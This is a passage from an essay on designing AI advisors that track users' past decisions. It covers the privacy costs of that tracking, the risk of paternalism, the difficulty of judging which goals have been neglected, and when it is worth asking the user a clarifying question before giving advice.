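| Profiles and memory make many models more agreeable | Tested, with exceptions |
| A model can recognize which pole a user has neglected | Inference |
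| The case for that pole changes what users decide | Inference, with some evidence that added arguments persuade few people |
| The organization does better as a result | Inference from paradox theory |

A first experiment could give both advisors to managers playing a business simulation over several simulated years, then compare their decisions and results.

### The costs of keeping track

Tracking requires memory, which made most of the models in Jain and colleagues' study more agreeable. A developer could reduce this risk by storing only the list of decisions, not the user's opinions or self-descriptions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results also suggest keeping profiles away from the question, although nobody has shown that this would preserve the benefits.

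The list of decisions is also sensitive. A list of ten business decisions may show which directors lost an argument and which teams head office distrusts. A personal list might include every time someone chose work over a partner. Either list may include information about people other than the one who benefits from the advice.

An advisor that points out a pattern in someone's choices can become paternalistic. Someone who has chosen work over friends ten times may have neglected those friends, or may want that life. Paradox theory gives less guidance here than in a company, because the two goods a person is choosing between may not depend on each other. Even a company can choose to specialize. Users should therefore be able to switch off the tracking of their choices, and the advisor should accept a considered "no" without repeating its argument later.

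The hardest question is who decides that a pole is neglected. The rule in the table treats a 40% weight as a 40% share of decisions, but a weight measures how much a good matters, not how often it should win. The rule also counts a decision about opening hours the same as one about customer data. The result also depends on how the advisor classifies each decision. Suppose the teams set local prices within limits from head office. If the advisor counts this, decision 2, as a win for control, the shortfall before decision 4 falls from 1.2 to 0.2 and the advisor says nothing about suppliers. A model's old leaning could return through such judgments, so the user needs to be able to see and correct the list.

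### When fitting is worth the trouble

A question to the user is worth more when the stakes are high and a mistake is hard to undo. Its value is roughly the chance that the answer will change the recommendation, multiplied by the cost of the wrong choice. If that chance is 20% and a mistake would cost $50,000, the question is worth $10,000. If the user can reverse the decision next week for $500, the question is worth only $100, and a quick recommendation that discloses the advisor's leaning may be enough.

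The right way to fit advice depends on what the advisor knows. If it knows the facts but not the manager's values, it can say how much weight a value would need to change the recommendation, and let the manager decide. An advisor that knows the manager's values but not the facts should ask about the facts before applying those values. Tracking past choices makes sense only when the advisor has a fairly complete record and the user has agreed to be tracked.

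Presenting the options equally is better than fitting advice to the person when the advisor would have to guess someone's values from age, nationality or a few old messages. It is also better for elections, where an advisor that tells each voter what suits their existing views could entrench a division that affects everyone.

The case for fitting advice to the situation and the person is strongest when a mistake would be harmful and hard to undo, and the user can easily supply the missing information. Before recommending that Ben lock his $5,000 bonus away for 30 years, an advisor should ask whether he might need the money this year.
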